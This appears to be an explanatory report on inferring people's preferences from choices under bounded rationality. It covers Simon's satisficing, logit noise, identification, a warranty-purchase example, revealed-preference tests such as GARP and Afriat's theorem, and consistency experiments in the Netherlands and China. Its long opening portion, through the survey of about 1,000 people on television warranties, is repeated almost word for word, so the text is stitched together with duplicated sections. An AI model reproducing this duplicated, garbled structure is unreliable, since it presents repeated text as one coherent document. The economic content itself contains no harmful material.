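# Inferring Preferences from the Choices of Boundedly Rational Agents

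## The inference problem and its parts

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what people value from what they do. Economists have done this since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. In his approach, someone who takes one option when another was available reveals a preference for the option they took. In 2000, computer scientists took up a version of the task called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they observe behaviour, usually a sequence of decisions, and look for a reward function that would explain it.

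Researchers in both fields infer preferences in order to use them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields together and give an example from each. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from data gathered under very high taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Inverse reinforcement learning researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

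People often choose badly, even given what they know. They misjudge odds, overlook options, stop planning after a few steps and click the wrong button. Researchers in both fields usually start by assuming that people choose well given what they know. An observer who ignores people's errors will record them as part of what people want, and whoever acts on the record may then give people more of what they chose by mistake.

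### From causes to a choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) divided a choice into parts that are still useful. The first two are the alternatives open to the person and the alternatives the person considers, which may be only some of those open. The next two are the outcomes that might follow and a pay-off function, which gives the value of each outcome to the person and which this report calls a utility function. The last is the person's information about which outcome follows from which alternative, which may include probabilities.

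A decision rule turns the agent's beliefs and values into a choice. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A more cautious rule ignores probabilities and picks the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. A shopper who follows the cautious rule will pay $20 for a warranty on a $200 device however reliable the device is, because without the warranty she could lose $200. The rule therefore matters to the observer as much as the beliefs and values do.

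Simon doubted that people follow the standard rule in any situation of real complexity, because he saw no evidence that they perform the computations. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, while a player who looks only for a clearly good line can get by with examining fewer than 100. He proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at some aspiration level, examine alternatives one after another, and take the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are not. This procedure is now called satisficing, and the wider idea, that people choose sensibly within limits on their information and computing power, is called bounded rationality. The term "bounded rationality" does not appear in the 1955 paper. Competition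 Policy International, in its introduction to a reprint, dates it to Simon's 1957 book.

Simon's example of a house sale shows how satisficing affects inference. A seller who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory accepts an offer of $16,000. He has not turned down $25,000, because nobody offered it. A fully calculating seller might have taken the same offer, since his best policy is also to set an acceptance price each day. Simon shows that this price equals what the seller can expect to get if he holds out today and sets his prices optimally from then on. To compute it, the seller needs nearly complete information about future offers. The satisficing seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. A single acceptance at $16,000 is consistent with both kinds of seller, even though the calculating seller bases his acceptance price on a forecast of future offers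 and the satisficing seller bases his on the offers he has received so far.

Economists and computer scientists share a more compact notation for sequential decisions. A *state* describes the agent's situation, such as the warranty price on the screen and the money in the shopper's account. The agent takes an *action*, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives the value of each action in each state, and the agent adds up these rewards over time, discounting later ones. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The planner is the procedure, possibly a bad one, that the agent uses to get from a reward function to a policy.

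A perfect planner creates a difficulty for the statistician. The best policy almost always names a single action in each state, so two shoppers in the same state who act differently would refute the model outright. The common remedy is to assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann or logit choice:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the reward from action a in state s plus the expected discounted value of what follows, the sum runs over all actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. The agent always takes the best action in the limit as σ goes to zero, and picks at random as σ grows without limit. For example, a shopper might know that her $200 device fails 5% of the time and value every dollar equally. Buying the warranty costs her $20, while going without costs $10 on average. She buys it 12% of the time if σ is $5 and 27% if σ is $10.

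The formula gives the same 27% purchase rate whatever the noise represents. Econometricians, Rawat and Rust explain, derive the formula by supposing that each action carries an extra pay-off that the agent sees and the observer does not. The formula follows if those hidden pay-offs have a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value, or Gumbel). On this interpretation, the 27% who bought made no mistake; perhaps they are bad at getting things repaired. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often reaches the same formula by rewarding the agent for randomness itself, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about randomness. If the noise is instead plain error, each of those buyers lost $10 in expectation.

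### From a choice back to its causes

The inverse problem is to recover the parts from the choices. Before estimating the parts, it helps to ask whether the data could determine them at all. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, tests this by imagining an observer with unlimited data of the kind at hand. A quantity is *identified* if only one value of it fits what this observer would know. Two values that fit equally well are observationally equivalent, and all the values equivalent to the true one make up the identified set. If the data rule out some values but leave more than one, the quantity is *partially identified*.

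Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of their budgets that households spend on food. If the average is 30%, the average share for clothing lies between zero and 70%. A larger survey with the same single question cannot narrow that range; only a new question or a new assumption can. Such partial identification is still useful. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, reviews three decades of work that combines data with credible assumptions to learn a good deal about a quantity without determining it exactly.

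Some of the ambiguity that choices leave about preferences is harmless. If a person always takes apples over pears, utilities of 2 and 1 describe her choices as well as 200 and 100 do. For choices among gambles, multiplying the whole utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no decision. In the noisy-rationality formula, doubling both σ and all the values changes no probability. An analyst can therefore fix the scale by convention.

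Conventions like this can introduce assumptions about the person, as an example from Lewbel shows. In a one-off choice, an analyst may set the utility of "none of these" to zero, because only differences between options matter. In a sequence of choices, doing so assumes that the value of "none of these" never changes from one period to the next, which may be false.

Whether ambiguity is harmless depends on how the answer will be used. Research on reward learning has made this precise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they generate the same data, for instance the same noisily rational policy. This sorts all reward functions into groups whose members cannot be distinguished using such data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds the idea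 of an application's ambiguity tolerance, under which the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result downstream. A retailer can forecast next month's warranty sales, at the same price and on the same web page, without knowing why people buy, but a friend deciding whether to talk a shopper out of the warranty needs to know the reason.

### One warranty, four explanations

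The shopper in the earlier example paid $20 for a warranty on a $200 device. A failure would cost her the full $200, and 5% of these devices fail, so her expected loss without the warranty is $10. Why did she buy the warranty?

(a) She may care only about expected dollars and be wrong about the failure rate. The warranty is worth at least $20 to her if she thinks the chance of failure is 10% or more.

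(b) She may know the rate and dislike risk. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that a given loss hurts more the less she has. Call her wealth after paying for the device W. She buys if

ln(W − 20) ≥ 0.95 ln W + 0.05 ln(W − 200)

and this holds only if W is about $244 or less. (It must also exceed $200, or a failure would leave her with nothing and the logarithm would be undefined.) With $1,000 to her name she would pay at most about $11.10, and with $10,000 about $10.10. So ordinary risk aversion can explain the purchase only for someone the $200 loss would nearly wipe out. Insurance data point the same way. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, cite earlier work on home insurance in which many customers paid $100 to cut their deductible by $500, with a claim rate below 5%. To fit such choices by risk aversion alone one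 has to assume extreme amounts of it.

(c) The warranty box on the web page may have already been ticked without her noticing. In that case her consideration set never included declining, and we can't infer anything about her beliefs or her attitude to risk from the purchase. Economists call a feature like the ticked box a frame.

(d) She may have slipped, as in the noisy-rationality formula with σ at $10.

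Mixtures of (a) and (b) also fit the purchase. A shopper with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would pay exactly $20 if she believed the failure rate was 9.1%, and one with $500 would do so at 8.0%. The purchase is compatible with every combination of belief and risk aversion along a curve between (a) and (b).

The explanations lead to different predictions when the situation changes. The table assumes that the shopper in (a) believes the rate is exactly 10% and that the shopper in (b) has exactly $244.

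| Explanation | She learns that 5% fail | The price rises to $25 | The box starts unticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong belief | Stops buying | Stops buying, unless she had put the rate at 12.5% or more | Still buys |
| (b) Risk aversion | Still buys | Stops buying, unless her wealth is below about $220 | Still buys |
| (c) Unnoticed box | Still "buys" | Still "buys" | Stops buying |
| (d) Slip | Buys 27% of the time, as before | Buys 18% of the time | Buys 27% of the time, as before |

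The cases also call for different help. In (a), an assistant could help by telling her the failure rate. In (b), the warranty serves its purpose, and the assistant should leave her alone. In (c) and (d), she would probably want her $20 back. An assistant that learned only that she buys warranties would keep buying them for her in all four cases.

Changing the price of the insured device also separates (a) from (b), and an analyst needs only sales records to use this test. Suppose the device cost $100 and still failed 5% of the time. The shopper in (a) would now pay up to $10, half as much as before. The shopper in (b) would pay only about $6.35, because a loss of $100 no longer threatens to ruin her. Abito and Salant built their analysis on this idea. In their example, a buyer pays $60 to cover a $400 repair with a 5% chance of failure, which fits either a perceived rate of 15% or strong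 risk aversion. If the repair cost $600, a buyer who misperceived the rate would pay $90, while a risk-averse buyer would pay $101.

They applied the method to television purchases recorded by a large American electronics retailer between 1998 and 2004. About one buyer in four took the warranty, paying an average of at least $90 to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400. The estimates strongly favored distorted probabilities over risk aversion as the explanation. Buyers acted as if a 5% failure rate were about 13.5%, and their estimated risk aversion was indistinguishable from zero.

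Abito and Salant then tested the effect of information directly. In an online survey, they asked roughly 1,000 people to imagine having just bought a $600 television and to name the most they would pay for three years of cover. Those who had to guess the failure rate guessed 13 to 15% on average, and their median offer was $50. The median was $25 among those told that the rate was 5%. The purchases were imaginary, but the guesses closely match the estimate from the sales data, and I would not expect two such different methods to agree by accident.

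## The inference problem and its parts

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what people value from what they do. In economics the practice dates from 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. In his account, someone who chooses one option when another was available has a revealed preference for the one they chose. Computer scientists took up a version of the task in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They observe behaviour, usually a sequence of decisions, and look for a reward function that would explain it.

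Researchers in both fields infer preferences in order to use them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields together and give an example from each. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars, and then predicted the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Another group used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

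Both fields usually start by assuming that people choose well, given what they know. But people often misjudge odds, overlook options, stop planning after a few steps and click the wrong button. An observer who ignores this will mistake the resulting errors for preferences, and anyone who acts on those inferred preferences may give people more of something they never wanted.

### From causes to a choice

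Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) divides a choice into parts that are still useful. The person has a set of alternatives and considers all or only some of them. Various outcomes might follow, and a utility function, which Simon calls a pay-off function, gives the value of each outcome to the person. The person also has information about which outcome follows from which alternative, which may include probabilities.

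A decision rule then turns the beliefs and values into a choice. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A more cautious rule is to pick the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the probabilities. A shopper who follows the cautious rule will pay $20 for a warranty on a $200 device however reliable the device is, since the worst case without the warranty costs $200. So the observer needs to know the rule as well as the beliefs and values.

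Simon doubted that people follow the standard rule in any situation of real complexity, because he saw no evidence that they perform the computations. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, while a player who looks only for a clearly good line can get by with examining fewer than 100. He proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at some aspiration level, examine alternatives one after another, and take the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises if satisfactory options turn up easily and falls if they don't. This procedure is now called satisficing, and the wider idea that people choose sensibly within limits on their information and computing power is called bounded rationality. The latter phrase does not appear in the 1955 paper. Competition Policy International,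 in its introduction to a reprint, dates it to Simon's 1957 book.

Simon's example of a house sale shows how satisficing affects inference. A seller who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory accepts an offer of $16,000. He has not turned down $25,000, because nobody offered it. A fully calculating seller might have taken the same offer, since his best policy is also to set an acceptance price each day. Simon shows that this price equals the amount the seller can expect to get if he holds out today and sets his prices optimally from then on. To compute it, he needs nearly complete information about future offers. The satisficing seller instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in. A single sale at $16,000 is consistent with both sellers, so an observer can't tell from it whether the acceptance price reflects a forecast of future offers or the offers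 received so far.

Economists and computer scientists share a more compact notation for sequential decisions. A *state* describes the agent's situation, such as the warranty price on the screen and the money in the shopper's account. The agent takes an *action*, and transition probabilities determine the next state. A *reward function* gives the value of each action in each state. The agent sums these rewards over time, discounting later ones. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent's *planner* is the procedure, possibly a bad one, that turns a reward function into a policy.

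A perfect planner creates a difficulty for the statistician. The best policy almost always names a single action in each state, so two shoppers in the same state who act differently would refute the model outright. The common remedy is to assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann or logit choice:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the reward from action a in state s plus the discounted value of what the agent can expect afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. The agent almost always takes the best action when σ is near zero and picks nearly at random when σ is very large. For example, suppose a shopper knows that her $200 device has a 5% chance of failing, and she values every dollar equally. Buying the warranty costs her $20, while going without it costs $10 on average. She buys it 12% of the time if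 σ is $5 and 27% of the time if σ is $10.

The formula does not specify what the noise stands for, and the purchase rate is 27% under each interpretation. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians derive the formula by assuming that each action carries an extra pay-off, which the agent sees and the observer does not, and that these pay-offs follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution. On that reading nobody errs, and the 27% who bought had reasons the observer cannot see. Perhaps they find it hard to get things repaired. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often reaches the same formula by rewarding the agent for randomness itself, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about randomness. One can also read the noise as error, in which case each of those buyers lost $10 in expectation.

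### From a choice back to its causes

The inverse problem is to recover the parts from the choices. Before asking how to estimate them, we should ask whether the data could determine them. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) says, roughly, that a quantity is *identified* if only one value of it fits what an observer would know given unlimited data of the kind at hand. Two values that fit equally well are observationally equivalent, and all the values equivalent to the true one make up the identified set. If the data rule out some values but leave more than one, the quantity is *partially identified*.

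Lewbel gives the example of a data set that records only the share of their budgets that households spend on food. If the average share is 30%, the average share for clothing lies somewhere between zero and 70%. Narrowing that range requires a new question or a new assumption, because asking more households the same question will never do it. Partial identification is still useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews three decades of work in which researchers combine data with credible assumptions to learn a good deal about a quantity without determining it exactly.

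Some of the ambiguity that choices leave about a person's utilities is harmless. If a person always takes apples over pears, utilities of 2 and 1 describe her choices as well as 200 and 100. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change any choice among gambles. In the noisy-rationality formula, doubling both σ and all the values leaves every probability unchanged. An analyst can therefore set the scale by convention.

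Conventions like this can add assumptions about the person, as an example from Lewbel shows. In a one-off choice, an analyst may set the utility of "none of these" to zero, because only differences in utility between options matter. In a sequence of choices, the same step means assuming that the value of "none of these" never changes from one period to the next, which may be false.

Whether an ambiguity does harm depends on what the answer will be used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that generate the same data, such as the same noisily rational policy, because no amount of that data can distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds the idea of an application's ambiguity tolerance, under which the ambiguity is harmless if every reward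 function in the group leads to the same result downstream. A retailer forecasting next month's warranty sales, at the same price and on the same web page, doesn't need to know why people buy, but a friend deciding whether to talk a shopper out of the warranty does need to know why the shopper wants it.

### One warranty, four explanations

The same shopper has paid $20 for a warranty on a $200 device. A failure would cost her the full $200, and 5% of these devices fail, so her expected loss without the warranty is $10. If we no longer assume anything about her beliefs or values, why did she buy the warranty?

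(a) She may care only about expected dollars and be wrong about the failure rate. The warranty is worth $20 to her if she thinks the chance of failure is at least 10%.

(b) She may know the rate and dislike risk. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that a given loss hurts more the less she has. Call her total wealth, after paying for the device, W. She buys if

ln(W − 20) ≥ 0.95 ln W + 0.05 ln(W − 200)

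and this holds only if W is about $244 or less. (It must also exceed $200, or the logarithm is undefined.) With $1,000 to her name she would pay at most about $11.10, and with $10,000 about $10.10. So this much risk aversion can explain the purchase only for someone whom a $200 loss would nearly wipe out. Evidence from insurance fits the calculation. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, cite earlier work on home insurance in which many customers paid $100 to cut their deductible from $1,000 to $500, with a claim rate below 5%. To fit such choices by risk aversion alone one has to assume extreme amounts of it.

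(c) The web page may have had the warranty box already ticked, and she may not have noticed. In that case declining never entered her consideration set, and the purchase carries no information about her beliefs or her attitude to risk. Economists call a feature like the ticked box a frame.

(d) She may have slipped, as in the noisy-rationality formula with σ at $10.

Mixtures of (a) and (b) also fit the purchase. A shopper with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would pay exactly $20 if she believed the failure rate was 9.1%, and one with $500 would do so at 8.0%. The purchase is compatible with every combination of belief and risk aversion on a curve between (a) and (b).

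The explanations predict different choices when the situation changes. In the table, the shopper in (a) believes the rate is exactly 10%, and the shopper in (b) has exactly $244.

| Explanation | She learns that 5% fail | The price rises to $25 | The box starts unticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong belief | Stops buying | Stops buying (she would need to believe in 12.5% or more) | Still buys |
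| (b) Risk aversion | Still buys | Stops buying (she would need wealth below about $220) | Still buys |
| (c) Unnoticed box | Still "buys" | Still "buys" | Stops buying |
| (d) Slip | Buys 27% of the time, as before | Buys 18% of the time | Buys 27% of the time, as before |

Each also calls for a different kind of help. In (a), it would help to tell her the failure rate. In (b), the warranty is worth its price to her, so no one should interfere. In (c) and (d), she would probably want her $20 refunded. A shopping service that recorded only that she buys warranties would keep selling them to her in all four cases.

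An analyst can also separate (a) from (b) with sales records alone, by using changes in the device's price. If the device cost $100 and still failed 5% of the time, the shopper in (a) would pay up to $10, half as much as before. The shopper in (b) would pay only about $6.35, because a loss of $100 no longer threatens to ruin her. Abito and Salant built their analysis on this idea. In their example, a buyer will pay $60 to cover a $400 repair with a 5% chance of failure, which fits either a perceived rate of 15% or strong risk aversion. If the repair cost rose to $600, the misperceiving buyer would pay $90 and the risk-averse one $101.

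They applied the method to television purchases recorded by a large American electronics retailer between 1998 and 2004. About one buyer in four bought the warranty, paying on average $90 or more to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400. The estimates strongly favour (a). Buyers acted as if a 5% failure rate were about 13.5%, and their estimated risk aversion was indistinguishable from zero.

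Abito and Salant then tested directly how people respond to information. They asked about 1,000 people online to imagine having just bought a $600 television and to name the most they would pay for three years of cover. Those who had to guess the failure rate guessed 13 to 15% on average, and their median offer was $50. The median was $25 among those first told that the rate was 5%. The purchases were imaginary, but the guesses closely match the estimate from the sales data, and two such different methods are unlikely to agree by accident.

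The same experiment shows how hard it is to change one cause at a time. Some participants guessed the failure rate before naming a price and others afterwards. Guessing first lowered the average offer from $73 to $54, although the median stayed at $50. Nobody had given these participants any information, so part of the effect of an informative message may come simply from making people think about the odds.

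Presentation mattered too. The retailer charged essentially the same prices in its shops and online, yet online buyers took the warranty only 4% of the time, about a seventh of the rate in the shops. After Abito and Salant adjusted for household, product and date, the rates still differed, at 12% online and 29% in the shops. Online sales made up only about 1% of the data, so the estimate of the gap is rough. A household's taste for risk presumably doesn't depend on where it shops. Abito and Salant suggest that a salesperson who mentions breakdowns makes them seem likelier. In that case the presentation changes the shopper's beliefs, and the shopper belongs in (a) rather than in (c), with people who fail to notice what they are buying.

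Wrong beliefs may not fully explain why people buy warranties. In *How do people value extended warranties?*, Huysentruyt and Read found in two field surveys that consumers greatly overestimate both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown, but that these errors alone did not explain their willingness to buy. Respondents seemed to neglect probability, paying attention to how bad a breakdown would be and hardly any to how likely it was. Such a shopper resembles the one who follows the cautious rule, and learning the true failure rate would not change her decision. The halved median in Abito and Salant's experiment counts against this as a general account, since people there did respond to the true failure rate. It may still be true of some buyers, and we can't tell from a median which explanation holds for the woman with the $200 device.

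## Testing whether choices fit any stable preference

A single warranty purchase has many possible explanations. Several purchases by the same shopper at different prices can be inconsistent with one another, and if they are, no stable preference explains all of them. Economists test for such inconsistencies using only the prices and the quantities bought, without assuming a particular form for the shopper's utility function.

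Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not depend on utility, which nobody could measure, so in 1938 he proposed a condition on the purchases themselves. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases and build a utility function from any list that passes. Economists now mostly use the version of Afriat's condition that Hal Varian published in 1982.

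### The axioms

On occasion t, a person faces prices p^t and buys a bundle x^t, which is a list of quantities, one for each good. Another bundle y would have cost p^t·y at those prices. If p^t·x^t ≥ p^t·y, she could have afforded y but chose x^t, so economists say that x^t is *directly revealed preferred* to y. The preference is strict if y would have cost less, because she could have bought y and had money left for something more.

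- The *weak axiom* is Samuelson's. If x^t is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle x^s, then x^s is not directly revealed preferred to x^t.
- Houthakker's *strong axiom* applies the same rule when a chain of direct comparisons leads from x^t to x^s.
- The *generalized axiom*, or GARP, is Varian's. If a chain leads from x^t to x^s, then x^s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x^t.

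Chains matter because purchases can clash as a group when no two of them clash. Suppose a woman makes these three purchases, with prices per pound:

| Occasion | Rice | Lentils | Beans | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | One pound of rice |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | One pound of lentils |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | One pound of beans |

A shopper buys rice when lentils are cheaper, lentils when beans are cheaper, and beans when rice is cheaper. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom. For example, she buys lentils when rice costs more than her $2 budget, so that purchase doesn't contradict her earlier choice of rice. But the three purchases together form a cycle, which violates both the strong axiom and GARP.

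GARP allows ties that the strong axiom rules out. If rice and lentils both cost $1 a pound, someone might buy two pounds of rice one day and two pounds of lentils the next. This violates the weak and strong axioms but satisfies GARP, since she may like the two bundles equally. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that the strong axiom characterises people whose utility function gives a single best bundle on every budget.

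### Afriat's theorem and the test

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. Otherwise some chain would give U(x^1) ≥ U(x^2) ≥ … > U(x^1), which is impossible. Afriat's theorem supplies the harder converse. For any finite list of purchases, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference fits the purchases and is *locally non-satiated*, meaning that as close as you like to any bundle there is a better one.
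2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u^t, and positive numbers λ^t, such that u^s ≤ u^t + λ^t p^t·(x^s − x^t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

In the third statement, u^t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ^t can be read as the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. If bundle s would have cost $3 less than bundle t at the prices of occasion t, its utility must be lower by at least 3λ^t. Given numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, an analyst can write down a utility function that fits:

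U(x) = min over t of [u^t + λ^t p^t·(x − x^t)]

The first statement implies the fourth, so no list of purchases from ordinary budgets can rule out concavity without also ruling out every non-satiated preference. This is surprising because concavity means, roughly, that extra amounts are worth less and less, which sounds like a substantial claim about a person.

The test itself is short:

1. For every pair of purchases, record whether the first is directly revealed preferred to the second.
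2. Complete the chains. Whenever a leads to b and b leads to c, record that a leads to c, and continue until nothing new appears. (This is the transitive closure.)
3. Look for a strict reversal, where a leads to b but b was bought when a would have cost less.

The purchases satisfy GARP if the search finds no reversal. In the grocery example, the second step records that rice leads to beans by way of lentils. The third step finds the reversal, because the woman paid $2 for beans when rice cost $1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reports that the calculation takes on the order of N³ operations for N purchases with Warshall's algorithm, a standard method. Another option is to solve Afriat's inequalities by linear programming, with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints. Either method takes little computation for a few dozen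 purchases.

### A violation and its size

Suppose a shop sells two unfamiliar teas, A and B, by the ounce. One week A costs $1 and B costs $2, and a customer buys two ounces of B. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two ounces of A. She spends $4 each time, when the bundle she bought in the other week would have cost $2. So each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

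Afriat's inequalities confirm that no utility function fits these choices. They require u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ², where the superscripts number the weeks. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is false for any positive λ¹ and λ².

GARP alone gives only a pass or a fail, and a single mistake can be enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far a person's choices are from passing. To compute it, we multiply every budget by a number e between zero and one, and count x^t as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than e times what the person spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no violation remains. In the tea example, the violation disappears once 4e falls to 2, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks every bundle the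 person bought above any bundle that would have cost over 5% less.

A single large violation can lower the index more than many small ones do. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also miss a violation that depends on an exact tie. Suppose both teas had cost $1 an ounce in the second week, and the customer had bought two ounces of A for $2. Two ounces of B would have cost the same, so her purchases still violate GARP. But shrinking that week's budget by any amount breaks the tie and removes the violation, so the index is 1.

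Other measures put the violation in different units. One is the share of purchases that an analyst can keep without a contradiction, which is half in the tea example. Another is the money that a trader could extract from the customer by buying each bundle in the week when it costs $2 and selling it to her in the week when she pays $4. His profit would be $4 on her total spending of $8. The choice of measure seems to matter little in practice. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed four such measures for the same people and found an average rank correlation of about 0.81 between them.

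### Could a random chooser pass?

Passing the test is weak evidence of a stable preference if almost anyone would pass. If prices never change and income only rises, each new bundle costs more than any earlier budget allowed, so no pattern of spending can violate GARP. The tea prices give a slightly stronger test because the two budget lines cross. If a customer picks a point at random along each line, she violates GARP only if her first choice falls in the third of the first line that she could have afforded in the second week, and her second choice falls in the third of the second line that she could have afforded in the first week. The chance of both is one in nine, so about 89% of random choosers would pass.

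Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers measure the test's power by simulating people who choose at random on the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP. Adding budgets increases the power if they cross in many places. However, random choice is an undemanding comparison, because few real shoppers choose that way and a person can do better than random while still making many errors.

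### The Dutch experiment

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the test to score the decisions of 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions, each time dividing points between a blue account and a red account. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer chose one of the 25 decisions at random and paid out its points at four to the euro.

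The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. On one line shown in the instructions, a person could take 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, giving up about two-thirds of a red point for each extra blue one. Someone who cared only about the average pay-off would put everything into the account where they could get more points, while someone who disliked risk would hold some of each.

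The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. Choi and colleagues found no violations for 269 people (23%), and 45% of the sample scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. They acknowledge that no natural threshold exists. They also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of whom violated GARP. The simulated choosers averaged 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

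On average, older participants needed budget cuts 5.1 percentage points larger than younger ones to remove their violations. The cuts were also 3.3 points larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points larger for people with low education than for those with high education, and 2.4 points larger for women than for men.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict household wealth. Among 517 households in which the person mainly responsible for the finances had taken part, they compared those with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. An increase of one standard deviation in that person's score was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, depending on the specification. Also controlling for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the estimate. When they used wealth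 in euros instead of its logarithm, the estimate was less precise and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

Better decisions might lead to wealth partly through home ownership, which the Dutch tax system strongly favoured. People in the study with higher scores were more likely to own a home. Still, the link between scores and wealth is a correlation in a modest sample, and wealth was self-reported. A cause that the analysis left out, such as family background, could affect both.

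### Whether the scores measure decision quality

If a consistency score measures a general ability to decide well, people who score well in one setting should score well in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used records of what 1,055 customers spent on meat and vegetables in each of 24 months, and asked the same customers to make 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were essentially uncorrelated across people on all four measures.

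To find the source of the gap, they gave another 302 customers three tasks in the same experimental format: one about risk, one about dividing money with a stranger, and one about choosing between ham and tomatoes. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.41, so some of the skill carries over between tasks. Within the supermarket, scores from one pair of years correlated with scores from another pair at only 0.11 to 0.19.

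I think that last result helps explain the missing correlation. A score that barely predicts itself from one period to the next mostly reflects noise or circumstance, so it can't correlate strongly with anything else. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket consistency varied with seasons, discounts and time of day. They also had to treat all meat as one good with an average price, and to assume that preferences between meat and vegetables don't depend on what else people buy. Someone who fills the freezer when prices are low may look inconsistent without having made a mistake. When Chen and colleagues imposed more structure on preferences, the supermarket scores agreed better with each other but remained unrelated to the scores from the experiment.

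A stricter comparison with random behaviour supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's actual spending shares among that person's budgets, then checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5% level, they were for 77% of people in the risk experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Someone who buys much the same mix every month scores well however the months are ordered, so we can learn little from her high score about how she responds to prices.

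So the experimental scores probably capture a skill at that kind of task, and the Dutch results suggest that the skill has some connection with wealth. The evidence does not support using one score to measure how well a person decides in general.

### Consistent choices can still be mistakes

A perfect score does not show that the person chose well. Choi and colleagues describe a participant who puts every point into the same account in every round. Her choices maximise a utility function that counts only the points in that account, so her index is 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever hers is the more expensive one, she could have had more points at the same odds by using the other. Twenty-nine of the 1,182 participants behaved almost exactly like this.

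To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's data, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Since the accounts differ only in name, a sensible person's choices should remain consistent when the two sets are combined. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They could run this stricter test only because they knew the odds and assumed that people prefer more money.

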